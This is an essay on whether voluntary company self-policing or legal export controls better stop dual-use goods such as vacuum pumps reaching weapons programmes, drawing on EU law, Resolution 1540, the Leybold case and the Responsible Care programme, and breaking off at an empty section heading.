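# Voluntary Industry Self-Policing and Legal Controls in Dual-Use Trade

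## Dual-use trade and the range of controls from voluntary to legal

Dual-use items are goods, materials, software and services that have civilian uses and can also serve a weapons programme. They include machine tools, lasers, strong alloys and vacuum pumps, as well as the related technical knowledge. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's main export-control law, defines them broadly enough to include items that assist "in any way" in the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device.

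Governments control dual-use trade because the people who run secret weapons programmes buy from it. Fuhrmann (2006), in *Industry and Nonproliferation*, pointed out that almost all the components of such a programme are dual-use, and the companies that export them operate outside direct state control. The seller is therefore often the first person able to stop a dangerous sale. A long-standing question is whether sellers will do so voluntarily or only when the law requires it. The same question now applies to AI developers, who largely set their own rules on how much help a model may give towards such weapons.

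### An enquiry for vacuum pumps

A hypothetical mid-sized company in Flanders makes vacuum pumps. Chip factories, coating plants and university laboratories buy such pumps, as do uranium enrichment plants. A trading company outside the European Union emails to ask for the price and earliest delivery date for twelve pumps, without naming the final customer.

If the company has an internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for checking products, buyers and uses before a sale, its staff will ask who the end user is. The end user is the person or body that will finally use the pumps, which is almost never a trading company. *Key Elements of an Effective Export Control System*, a guide to nuclear export controls from exportcontrols.info, lists many further checks, including whether the pumps fit the buyer's line of business, whether the customer is offering cash for something that buyers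 normally finance, whether it has turned down the warranty, and whether a freight-forwarding firm is listed as the final destination. An innocent buyer can show any one of these warning signs, so staff have to consider them together.

They will also check the names against official lists of suspect buyers, but this is of limited help because such buyers can use many names. *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*, by Daniel Salisbury for the Arms Control Association, cites Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, whose American indictment listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

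The company must then check whether its product is on a control list, an official catalogue of items that exporters may not send abroad without permission. The entries usually include technical thresholds. For nuclear-related goods, these come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), which a group of supplier governments agreed. The general entry for vacuum pumps covers those with an inlet at least 380 millimetres across, a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres per second, and the ability to reach a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals, about an eight-millionth of atmospheric pressure. A pump must meet all three conditions, so one with a 370-millimetre inlet falls outside the entry.

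A separate entry covers bellows-sealed scroll pumps, in which a metal bellows keeps the process gas away from lubricants and outside air. Its flow threshold is only 50 cubic metres per hour, roughly a thousandth of the figure in the general entry. The entry applies only to pumps that can compress gas by two to one and in which every surface the gas touches is made of certain materials, such as stainless steel or nickel. A salesperson therefore cannot tell from size alone whether a pump is on the list, which covers second-hand pumps as well as new ones.

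These guidelines do not bind the pump maker directly, but governments write the entries into their own law. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses the letter N to mark entries from the group's dual-use list. The European Union's equivalent list is Annex I of the 2021 regulation.

If the pumps are on the list, the company needs an export licence (an "authorisation" in the European text), which is government permission to send a listed item abroad. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user, normally for up to two years. The company must supply complete information about the end user, the destination and the intended use, usually with a signed end-use statement. Officials weigh this information against treaty obligations, sanctions, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. They also check whether another member state has already refused an essentially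 identical sale and, if one has, must consult it before deciding. They can refuse a licence or revoke one they have already granted.

If the inlet measures 370 millimetres and no other entry covers the pump, the company needs no licence by default, but a catch-all control may still apply. Such a control is a legal duty covering unlisted items that the exporter knows, suspects or has been told by the authorities may serve a weapons programme. Under the European Union regulation, if the authorities have told the company that the pumps may be meant for such a use, it needs a licence. If the company itself is aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. If it only has grounds for suspicion, the regulation leaves the matter to each member state. Flanders and Wallonia require a licence on suspicion, according to a list of national measures in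 the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). More than half of the member states have extended the control to suspected uses, according to the National Law Review.

The catch-all control only partly makes up for the limits of a list, because it depends on what officials or the exporter know. Officials cannot warn the pump maker about a buyer they have never heard of, and a company that has asked no questions may have no suspicion to act on. The duty to notify also covers only items that the exporter "proposes to export". A pump maker that dislikes the email and deletes it proposes no export, so on the plain text it has nothing to report, and the trading company can write to the next manufacturer that afternoon.

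If the sale goes ahead, the company files an export declaration, which customs officers can compare with the contents of the crates. The company then keeps its records for five years, including the names of the parties and the end use where it knows them, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the law. By this stage, the state has decided whether a listed pump can be exported, and the company has made nearly all the other important choices: whether to answer, what to ask, how to classify the pump, and whether its doubts amounted to suspicion.

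### What Resolution 1540 requires

The international rule behind these national laws is UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004). It followed the discovery of the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all member states.

When the Council "decides" something, states must comply. It decided that all states must adopt and enforce effective laws prohibiting any non-state actor from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also establish domestic controls over related materials, including export controls, end-user controls, and criminal or civil penalties for violations. Each state has some discretion over what counts as "appropriate" and "effective", but it may not leave the matter to its companies.

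The resolution uses a weaker verb for industry. The Council "calls upon" states to develop ways to work with industry and the public and inform them "regarding their obligations under such laws". Fuhrmann complained, fairly, that this mandate was vague and was the only mention of industry in the whole text. But the obligations it refers to are clearly legal ones. The passage gives companies no separate voluntary role, and it makes no sense in a country that has no such laws.

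The dispute over self-policing is therefore about how voluntary action can relate to legal controls. Voluntary action might add to them, as when the Flemish company turns away a questionable buyer of unlisted pumps. It might precede them, if the company stops selling a model years before any government lists it. Or it might replace some of them, if officials stop examining each shipment because they trust the company's own checks. The resolution leaves room for the first two, because it defines "related materials" as those covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists, and most pumps are not among them.

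### From private policy to legal duty

The instruments available run from a promise that a company makes to itself up to a duty with inspectors behind it.

A company's private policy has the least legal force of these controls, but its rules are not always the least strict. Our pump maker might refuse to sell to any trader who will not name the end user, whether or not the pump is on a control list. Leybold, a German vacuum-technology company, built a compliance system in the early 1990s that went beyond what German law required. Only the company's own managers enforce such a policy, and they can drop it when business is poor.

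An industry code is a promise that companies make together. Project Alpha, which King's College London ran with British government sponsorship, invited companies to become "Partners Against Proliferation". Those that joined pledged to follow good practice beyond the legal minimum, make sure their business partners did the same, and share information about suspicious enquiries. A company that broke the pledge would lose some standing and perhaps some customers.

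Governments issue official guidance that is not legally binding. The European Commission's recommendation on compliance programmes for research organisations, published on EUR-Lex, gives universities a framework for identifying and managing export risks. Similarly, the US Commerce Department has long urged exporters to know their customers and look for "red flags".

The law can also give effect to a code without forcing anyone to adopt it. In the strongest version, the authorities treat a company that follows an approved code as having met its legal duty. European dual-use law stops short of this but makes some licences conditional on an internal compliance programme. An exporter that wants a global licence, which can cover many shipments to several buyers or countries, must run such a programme unless the authorities waive the condition. According to the UK government's *New dual use regulation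 EU 2021/821* (2021), a programme is also a condition for using a general licence for transfers of software and technology within a corporate group. A company that chooses not to run one can still apply for licences one by one.

That bargain has not always attracted many companies. Bauer and Bromley, in *The role of industry in dual-use and arms trade control*, describe a parallel scheme for defence goods, under which certified companies could receive shipments from other member states on easier terms. By the end of January 2016, only 48 companies in 14 countries were certified. They attribute this largely to confusion over the benefits, because governments had written their general licences differently. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that companies dislike certification itself.

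At the legal end of the range, companies have a duty backed by penalties and inspection. Romania's dual-use legislation explicitly requires a compliance programme. German law requires companies to name a senior manager who is personally liable for breaches. This rule was part of the reforms Germany made after its companies had supplied Iraq's weapons programmes. Fuhrmann credited Poland with being the first country to oblige everyone trading in controlled items to adopt a government-certified programme. A decade later, Bauer and Bromley found that Poland still required a programme for arms exports but now only recommended one for dual-use goods.

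The Polish case shows that whether a compliance programme is voluntary or legally required depends on what happens to a company that drops it, rather than on the programme's contents. The same checklist can be a private policy in one country, a condition for an easier licence in another and a statutory duty in a third.

### The two positions, and what could decide between them

Most supporters of voluntary action would keep licences, but they argue that the law cannot reach far enough. No government could sensibly license every industrial control system that a centrifuge plant might need, because most large factories use them too. The 2013 Arms Control Association article reports that every nuclear-related case in that year's UN investigation of sanctions on Iran involved at least some items that were not on the relevant sanctions list. Only sellers see enquiries for such items in time to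 act. They also have reason to do so, since a supplier linked to a foreign weapons programme can lose its reputation and its largest customers. Project Alpha, after working with more than 300 companies and trade bodies, found many of them willing to share what they knew if they could do it cheaply and in confidence.

The opposing view is that companies police themselves well because they fear prosecution, and that where the law is weak, most will sell rather than refuse a buyer. Refusing a buyer loses a sale, and checking buyers takes staff, software and training. In a British government survey of more than 500 exporters in 2009, 82 per cent estimated the burden at between 1 and 10 per cent of revenue, and another 12 per cent estimated it higher. Even 1 per cent is a serious sum for a small manufacturer whose competitor spends nothing. exportcontrols.info leans towards this view, warning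 that without government support companies "might not take the initiative" to limit sensitive trade.

The most frequently cited figure comes from a 2000 University of Georgia survey, which found that 22 per cent of leading American exporters of high-technology goods had no compliance programme. Fuhrmann took this as a sign of neglect, but it can also be used to support self-policing, because 78 per cent had adopted a programme that no law required. However, all of the exporters faced stiff penalties for breaking the licensing rules, and a programme is a sensible way to avoid them. The survey does not show whether firms acted from conscience or from fear of the penalties. It does suggest that penalties alone are not enough, because 81 per cent of respondents blamed violations on a general lack of knowledge of the rules.

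Better evidence would separate companies' motives. The strongest evidence for self-policing would be a company that turned down legal sales, at a real cost, when no new rule was in prospect. It would also matter whether the buyer got the pumps elsewhere, since a refusal achieves little beyond satisfying the company's conscience if a competitor fills the order. The best test of legal controls would compare the same industry before and after a legal duty took effect, or similar companies under different national rules. In either case, the companies outside a scheme matter more than its members, because a determined buyer needs only one seller.

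The surviving record is also skewed. Prosecutions and inspections leave files, but the pump maker that deleted the email left none, so counting scandals will make self-policing look worse than it is. Relying on what companies publish will make it look better than it is, because they choose which refusals to mention.

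## Why some companies refuse sales the law allows

The case for voluntary action is that sellers can act before anyone applies for a licence, and that many sales never lead to an application. Fuhrmann observed that weapons programmes buy sensitive technology, lawfully or on the black market, rather than steal it, which means there is nearly always a seller who could have refused.

### What a seller can do that a licensing office cannot

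In November 1982, two officials from Iraq's nuclear weapons project visited Leybold, a German vacuum-technology company, to learn about electron-beam welders. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) describes the visit, drawing on a captured Iraqi report. The visitors hid what they wanted the welders for. Companies don't need a licence to receive visitors, so a government would hear of such a meeting only if the company mentioned it.

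Sellers can also connect enquiries that look unrelated. In the early 1990s Leybold began keeping databases of sensitive requests. After India failed to obtain one item, a trading company in Bangkok and later a firm in Moscow made the same request. Leybold refused both. Its export control manager, Bernhard Herkert, said in 1993 that this had happened "more than once". The German authorities would have seen the later requests only if Leybold had applied for a licence.

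A seller can often judge better than the government whether an order fits its stated use. Hund and Seward (2011), in *Self-Regulation to Promote Nonproliferation*, argue that companies know what their products can do and who normally uses them, and that in many cases they have better information than the government about suspect end users. One of Leybold's forms had 26 questions about each customer, including whether the customer kept Leybold's staff out of parts of its plant and whether the equipment would stand next to a military site. An engineer who goes to install a furnace can see such things, while a licensing officer usually has only the paperwork.

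This advantage has limits. A company can know its product well without knowing how a weapons programme would use it. Leybold told Albright and Gray that the staff who sold welders to Iraq had no reason for suspicion because they did not know that such machines help to make centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Companies also tend to know less than governments about front companies. When Leybold later asked Germany and the United States about particular end users, it found that neither country had a central database and that much of the information was classified.

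A seller of unlisted goods can act on a doubt too slight for an official to act on. For *A role for industry in promoting nuclear security and nonproliferation*, Hund, Seward and Elkhamri (2009) surveyed 14 makers of dual-use items and reported that skilled buyers ask for goods that fall "under the radar", meaning goods that need no licence and seem to have no sensitive use. Even where no catch-all control applies, a seller that dislikes a buyer's answers can decline to quote a price without having to explain why.

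Company rules can also cover sales that a licensing office has no power to stop. Olson, Finlay and Mufti (2013), in *A Go-to-Market Strategy*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, point out that supply chains extend beyond a government's borders, where its authority mostly ends. A German parent company can forbid its American subsidiary to fill an order that American law allows. It can also turn away a customer at home who might later take the goods abroad, although a domestic sale needs no export licence. Large buyers can spread such rules to their suppliers. Decker and Rauhut (2016), in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, describe an American effort to persuade companies that assemble other firms' components to favour suppliers with strict controls.

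After any of these refusals, the buyer can still try another seller, as the requests from Bangkok and Moscow show. To prevent that, the seller has to warn other sellers or the authorities. Albright and Gray report that some firms tipped off their governments about suspicious exports and even helped with sting operations. But a tip does not always solve the problem. Consarc, a New Jersey company with a contract to build special furnaces for Iraq, told the US Commerce Department that the furnaces might end up in weapons work, and still ran into trouble over the contract.

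Warning competitors is harder still. According to Hund and Seward, companies worry that sharing information about customers could appear to violate antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. They also fear that officials will hold them responsible for any wrongdoing they report. Hund and Seward proposed an independent body that would collect suspicious requests anonymously and pass them to its members and the government. Olson and colleagues, who drew on about 85 interviews in industry and 52 with American officials, heard repeatedly that sharing information with the government was "largely a one-way relationship", which gives companies little reason to keep reporting.

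### The argument for doing more than the law requires

A company can obey the law and its goods can still reach a weapons programme, because buyers for such programmes study the controls and adapt to them, as the Arms Control Association article noted. Several researchers have concluded from this that companies should check customers and share information beyond what the law requires. They disagree about what would make companies do it.

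Hund and Elkhamri (2005) made an early case for self-regulation in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation*, written at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They proposed that nuclear and dual-use companies set up joint organisations. These would begin with a code of conduct and later move to reporting, internal audits and outside certification. Members would share training and good practice, deal with regulators as a group and perhaps get a "green lane" for shipments to approved recipients.

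Hund and Elkhamri drew their evidence from four other industries, and it is less encouraging than they suggest. Diamond traders got round United Nations embargoes on stones sold by rebel groups by claiming ignorance, until public outrage threatened their trade. The certification scheme that followed, the Kimberley Process, relies on governments for enforcement. Chemical companies acted after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. Fertiliser makers acted after bombers had used ammonium nitrate in several attacks, including the one in Oklahoma City. Only the cement producers acted without a disaster of their own, while governments were negotiating over climate change. Since these industries organised themselves after a shock or under pressure, they give little reason to hope that exporters will do so beforehand. Hund and Elkhamri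 also thought dual-use companies were the hardest to organise, because they belong to so many different industries.

A University of Georgia survey published in 2005 covered 120 leading American exporters of munitions and dual-use goods. Nearly 54 per cent of the companies had reported violations of their own, and nearly 27 per cent had received a warning letter from the government. The companies scored 76 out of 100 on an index of good practice, and the researchers expected the average exporter to do worse. The first figure shows that mistakes were common, but also that many companies admitted them. The survey examined how well companies obeyed the licensing rules, so it does not show how many turned down legal business.

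Stewart (2012) argues in *Antiproliferation* that almost all firms will work to avoid direct involvement in weapons proliferation, but that they often lack the systems, expertise and information to recognise it. If he is right, guidance and better information from governments would help a great deal. Hund and Weise (2016) give this some support in *Engaging Industry in Supporting Self Regulation*, which found that manufacturers generally know the export restrictions on their goods but often do not connect their work with nuclear weapons or see themselves as part of the nuclear supply chain. However, companies can also find it convenient not to ask questions, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish this from a lack of knowledge about what to ask.

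Olson and colleagues give more weight to financial motives. They accept that regulation will remain central, but argue that in some cases governments are near the limit of what restrictions and prosecutions can achieve, and that self-regulation rewarded by the market is "an under-leveraged tool". They also found that the most vigilant companies face "economic disincentives" to do more unless illicit trade directly hurts their profits, so they looked for rewards, such as cheaper insurance for companies that meet agreed standards. In one of their own examples, however, an American customs programme offered fewer inspections and faster processing to importers with secure supply chains, and many members told the interviewers that the benefits had not matched the promises.

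Decker and Rauhut reached a similar view after more than 150 interviews on nuclear security, a field in which they expected binding international standards to take years. They concluded that voluntary standards need incentives, independent audits and executives who answer personally for failures. A good example is the "N stamp", the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality mark for nuclear components. Suppliers may have to invest heavily to earn it, but some contracts require it, and insurers and regulators give credit for it. The comparison is only partly reassuring for export controls, because the buyer of a reactor part wants it to be sound, while a chip factory choosing a vacuum pump gains nothing from knowing whom else the maker has refused to supply.

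### Leybold before the charter

Leybold is the most fully documented example of a company that went beyond its legal duties. Albright (2002) describes the case at length in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*. In the 1970s and 1980s, the company sold a range of equipment to nuclear programmes outside international inspection in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa.

The sales that did Leybold the most harm were three electron-beam welders for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) linked two of them, both built in Germany, to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. Iraq had used the smaller one for research at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The larger one was meant for a centrifuge plant under construction at Al Furat, but Iraq had not used it because the embargo that followed its invasion of Kuwait had held up missing components. The third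 came from Leybold's American subsidiary in 1988, and inspectors connected it with Iraq's missile programme or its general military industry.

How much Leybold knew is disputed. The inspectors first said that the two German welding machines had special attachments for holding centrifuge rotors, and suspected that company officials must have understood the purpose. Leybold produced evidence that the attachments were standard fixtures for cylindrical tubes, and the inspectors later called that explanation "plausible". A more serious allegation concerns a foundry that Iraq considered buying in the mid-1980s but did not buy. According to Albright, an Iraqi negotiator's trip report clearly shows that Leybold officials knew the foundry was for making uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Leybold has denied knowingly exporting anything to a nuclear weapons programme, and investigations in the United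 States and Germany led to no successful prosecution. Its officials conceded, however, that weak German laws and the attitudes of its own employees had discouraged questions about end use.

Olson and colleagues give a milder version, in which inspectors in 1991 found Leybold vacuum pumps attached to equipment that can enrich uranium. They say no control list then covered the pumps and the company had supplied them "innocently". The two accounts may both be true of different goods, but theirs describes a gap in the lists, while Albright's describes a company that preferred not to ask. Albright's version deserves more weight because he drew on inspectors' findings, Iraqi documents and a day of interviews at the company's headquarters, while Olson and colleagues tell the story briefly, as an illustration.

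### What the charter forbade

Leybold had already lost a good deal of business in Japan and the United States because of critical press reports when it installed a new management team in October 1990 under Horst Heidsieck, its chairman and chief executive. Some employees lost their jobs, including a very senior official. Olson and colleagues attribute the company's change in attitude to the discovery of its pumps in Iraq. By Albright's dates, however, the change began months before inspectors could enter the country, so the earlier criticism must have played a part.

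In May 1991 Leybold set up a Corporate Export Controls Office, with Herkert as its first head. Staff had to complete a form at every main stage of a sale, from the first price request to the shipment. The shipping department could not release anything without the office's signature, even to a customer in Germany. The rules covered spare parts worth more than 5,000 marks, or of any value if they were going to one of the more than 35 countries that the German government considered sensitive. An employee who broke the rules risked dismissal or legal action.

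The charter followed in March 1992. It put the goal of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above the company's commercial interests, and it bound Leybold's subsidiaries as well as the parent company. It also ruled out sales that German law allowed, in three situations:

- Leybold would not supply goods, technology or services, directly or through others, if it knew or had reason to believe that the customer would use them for nuclear weapons or for missiles and other systems able to carry them. This applied even when the export was legal.
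- It would show the same restraint in domestic sales if it had reason to believe that someone would divert the product to a nuclear weapons project in a sensitive country.
- If doubts about the end use remained after it had consulted the authorities, it would not export.

These rules applied only to countries without nuclear weapons that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent, that lacked "full-scope" safeguards (international inspection of all their nuclear activities), or that the company considered sensitive for other reasons. The charter did not cover chemical or biological weapons.

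### Whether it changed sales

By 1993 the new office had handled about 3,500 export cases and, according to Herkert, had turned down many orders. Albright gives no total for the refusals, but he quotes letters about two of them.

In 1992 the Soreq Nuclear Research Center in Israel asked Leybold for spare parts for about 100 vacuum pumps it had bought from the company over the previous 20 years. German law allowed the sale, but Leybold refused, saying it had stopped supplying certain customers in countries without full-scope safeguards. Soreq's purchasing manager replied that the centre could get compatible heating elements from no other supplier and that some of its pumps might come to "an abrupt and permanent end".

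That summer a Leybold subsidiary told the Indian government that it would not start up a vacuum furnace it had sold to the country's atomic energy department for civilian use. An Indian official wrote of his "sense of shock" that a reputable German firm would not honour a contract, and warned that his government might review all its business with the company. Leybold eventually paid the Indian buyer a substantial penalty.

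Leybold said the new policy cost it tens of millions of marks in lost business, although it expected to earn more than that elsewhere. Albright and Gray judged the policy amounted to an embargo on dual-use sales to Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria. The last four belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so Leybold relied on its own suspicions as well as on treaty membership.

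Most of this evidence comes from Leybold officials who were trying to repair the company's reputation. The letters are better evidence, because disappointed customers had no reason to flatter Leybold. The letters and the penalty show that the company turned away business that German law allowed, and that doing so cost it money. They do not show how often this happened, or how many doubtful orders still got through.

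### Reputation as a motive

Heidsieck spoke of a company's duty to check "on its own initiative" whether an export was justified. Albright and Gray also reported a more practical aim, to restore Leybold's credibility.

Reputation can restrain a seller only if its misconduct is discovered and matters to people the company depends on, such as customers, insurers, lenders or licensing officials. Someone has to find the goods in a weapons programme and trace them to their maker, and the news has to reach those people. This happened to Leybold after Iraq lost a war. Inspectors searched the country and saw the company's welders, which they might never have seen otherwise. Newspapers named Leybold as the supplier, customers in two of its important markets took their business elsewhere, and officials at the US Defense Department and the CIA openly criticised it.

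Reputation can also push a company towards making the sale. The Indian official complained that Leybold broke its promises, and a manufacturer that refuses to start up a furnace it has sold may frighten other customers who rely on its engineers. A strict policy makes commercial sense only if the buyers who approve of it are worth more than those who resent it, and Leybold's managers evidently thought they were.

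Large, well-known companies are usually thought to have the most to lose from a damaged reputation. Hund and Weise describe a 2015 meeting in Wiesbaden on Resolution 1540 at which one industry speaker called reputational risk the most important consideration. A scandal over a single pump could hurt a large company's sales across its whole range, so refusing the order would cost less. Famous companies also attract disproportionate attention. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, note that campaigners against poor working conditions picked out Nike and Starbucks, although the two companies' suppliers were no worse than those of their rivals.

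Barnett and King's study is mainly about shared reputation, the standing of a whole industry, which one member's scandal can damage. They reasoned that outsiders tend to judge companies as a group because it is hard to judge them one at a time. To test this, they followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which had killed or injured someone. For each accident, they compared a company's share price over the next five days with the price they would otherwise have expected. The shortfall is a rough measure of what investors thought the accident would cost that company.

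Over the whole period, the companies that had the accidents lost about 1 per cent of their expected value on average. Other companies also lost money if they owned a plant in the same branch of the industry. An average accident elsewhere cost them about 0.3 per cent before Bhopal and about 1.1 per cent in the five years after it. The loss became negligible once the industry had launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme.

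These are averages from very noisy data. The accidents and the other factors in the model explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in share prices, and Barnett and King took no position on whether losses of this size had led companies to set up the programme. Among the companies that had accidents, the larger ones lost a much smaller share of their value, perhaps because they had other lines of business and better public relations. This complicates the belief that large companies have the most to lose, even if they are more likely to be named in the newspapers.

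How far the finding applies to dual-use trade is uncertain. An explosion makes the news the same day, while Leybold's sales to Iraq in the 1980s came under inspection only in 1991. Chemical companies also form a recognisable industry, whereas makers of lasers, pumps and carbon fibre do not, so a scandal over a pump is unlikely to hurt a laser company. The effect could exist among makers of vacuum pumps, which would give each a reason to care how the others behave. But a careless company would then bear only part of the damage from its own scandal, with the rest falling on its competitors.

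### Silent refusals, obscure sellers and a tightening law

Companies seldom publish the sales they turn down, so researchers have looked at what they say about their policies. Hund and Weise report a review of 254 Japanese companies chosen because they were likely to have sound compliance programmes. Only 31 of them, or 12 per cent, made clear commitments on their websites to export control and nonproliferation. These included 5 of the 14 makers of electrical goods and 1 of the 21 chemical companies. Such a statement does not prove that a company has ever refused a sale, and companies without one may refuse many. But restraint can win customers only if they hear about it, so the low figure suggests that most of these companies saw little commercial value in publicising it.

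The motive is weaker still for little-known companies. Of the 14 dual-use manufacturers that Hund and colleagues surveyed, some were ready to consider a voluntary programme, while one said it was too small to have the time. Later research at the same laboratory suggested that the United States alone probably has thousands of manufacturers of sensitive dual-use technology. Most have no famous brand to protect, and many sell to other manufacturers who never see a headline about them. The trading companies that approach them have even less to fear from bad publicity. Li Fang Wei, the missile supplier with 13 company names, could drop any name that became notorious. If the best-known manufacturers refuse to sell to a buyer like him, he may just turn to obscure ones.

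Leybold changed in unusual circumstances, after a scandal and while Germany was tightening its export law. The reforms made Heidsieck personally answerable for any illegal export, which gave him a strong reason to want to see every doubtful order. Albright and Gray wrote that the company's principles were meant to satisfy stricter laws in Germany and the United States as well as to restore its credibility. An ordinary wish to stay well within the new rules could explain much of the company's new system.

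American pressure was also behind at least one refusal. After the Gulf War, a US Attorney in Connecticut opened a criminal investigation into the welder that Leybold's American subsidiary had sent to Iraq. During the investigation, Leybold's German subsidiary told India that US authorities had "strongly advised" against starting the furnace. The work was outside American jurisdiction, so the company was free to ignore the advice, but it had good reason not to offend the government investigating it.

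The Soreq case is harder to explain by fear of prosecution. The spare parts were legal to export, the customer had been buying from Leybold for 20 years, and Herkert attributed the refusal to the company's own policy in his letter. But Leybold's name was already linked with Iraq's bomb programme, and the company could not risk another such story. A pump maker with a clean record would have had much less to gain by refusing the same order.

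## Free riding in voluntary schemes

Unlike Leybold, a pump maker with no damaged reputation to repair gets only part of the benefit of refusing sales, because the industry's clean reputation helps every company in it, including those that ask their buyers nothing. A free rider benefits from other companies' restraint without bearing its cost. Trade associations have tried to hold their members to common codes despite the temptation to free ride, and researchers have measured the results most closely at American chemical plants.

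### What restraint is worth to one company

Suppose that a scandal over a weapons-related sale would cost the makers of a certain product $2 billion between them. One maker could check its buyers properly for $500,000 a year, which would lower the yearly chance of a scandal by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented. A company that counts only its own money will act alone only if:

*its share of the loss × the loss × the cut in the risk > the cost*

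If checks costing $500,000 a year cut the industry's annual chance of losing $2 billion by 0.1 percentage points, they are worth $2 million a year to the industry. But a company that pays for them alone receives only its own share of that benefit. A company that would bear 30 per cent of the loss gains $600,000 and acts, while one that would bear 2 per cent gains $40,000 and does not. A company must bear more than 25 per cent of the loss to gain more than it spends, so in an industry of five equal companies, each bearing 20 per cent, none would act alone.

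An agreement to act together does not remove the incentive to free ride. Suppose fifty companies would each bear 2 per cent of the loss, and each company's checks cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If all fifty pay for checks, the risk falls by five points, and each company spends $500,000 to cut its expected loss by $2 million. Yet each company would save $500,000 by dropping out and add only $40,000 to its own expected loss.

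The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to prevent free riding, while in a small group one or two members may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, applied his argument to chemicals. They reasoned that a company like DuPont depends so much on the industry's reputation that it may gain from improving it even while others free ride. Large producers do not all depend on that reputation equally, however. General Electric made many chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company.

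The rule leaves out the people a weapon might kill, because harm to them does not appear in the company's accounts. Some managers care about these people, but Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expected such managers to be rare in competitive industries, because shareholders would replace them or cheaper rivals would drive them out of business. He allowed, however, that the owners of a private company might accept lower profits.

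The rule also assumes that a scandal does the same damage to each company no matter which company caused it. If the guilty company bears most of the damage, careful checks protect the company that makes them, and free riding matters less. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents also hurt other companies' share prices, so at least part of the damage in that industry was shared.

In dual-use trade, the reduction in risk is the most doubtful term. A company that installs a filter on its chimney certainly reduces pollution. But if a company refuses to sell a pump and the buyer gets a similar one from a competitor, the industry's risk of a scandal hardly changes, although the scandal would not involve the first company's pump.

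### Joining without meaning it

A scheme that does attract members may draw in companies that want to hide poor conduct, a problem economists call adverse selection. If pump makers set up a scheme with a badge, a careless maker may want the badge more than a careful one does, because it is more likely to face questions about its conduct. King and Lenox compared membership to insurance. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

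Other members may adopt the rules on paper without doing the work, which economists call moral hazard. Even a company that joined in good faith might set up customer checks and then let them lapse after a few years because nobody ever asks to see them.

Adverse selection and shirking both depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad. King and Lenox pointed out that a scheme can make it harder to tell them apart, because a common badge hides differences in how companies respond to public pressure. Without the scheme, outsiders could learn something about each company from those differences.

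The obvious remedy is to expel bad members, and an association has few other penalties. Lenox noted that fines raise antitrust concerns, and that antitrust law also stops members from boycotting companies that stay outside or raising prices for them. A company that dislikes its punishment can leave. Expulsion therefore hurts only if membership is valuable, but a valuable membership also attracts companies with something to hide. To avoid them, an association has to monitor what its members do.

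Lenox gave some evidence that expulsion matters. He and Jennifer Nash had compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, and Lenox offered the explanation based on expulsion as speculation.

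### Whether shame and example can do the job

Some scholars think that economists exaggerate the need for penalties. As King and Lenox describe their argument, executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, even in a closed meeting. Regular contact can also change what managers regard as part of their job, so that a plant manager who once thought only about the plant itself begins to think about its neighbours. Companies also learn from each other, and a member that hears about a safer or cleaner method that saves money needs no penalty to adopt it.

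If this view is right, poor performers should improve quickly after joining, because they face the most embarrassment and have the most to learn, and members as a whole should improve faster than non-members. If shirking has the stronger effect, members should improve more slowly than non-members, because membership relieves the pressure on them to improve.

Customers could also enforce the rules. *New Self-Governance* argues that a "critical mass" of the companies that buy from an industry can impose rules on all their suppliers, without unanimous agreement. A supplier that free rides then loses orders, which gives it a reason to comply. This works only if the buyers want the rule, and the chip factories that buy vacuum pumps have little reason to want it.

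### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

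The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, emergency planning, transport and dealings with customers. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. According to King and Lenox, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

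Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About one plant in ten answered all nine.

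Responsible Care is therefore a good test of a scheme without sanctions. Members and non-members alike had to obey federal rules on pollution and workplace safety, so the researchers could measure only what the programme added to those rules.

### Members' pollution

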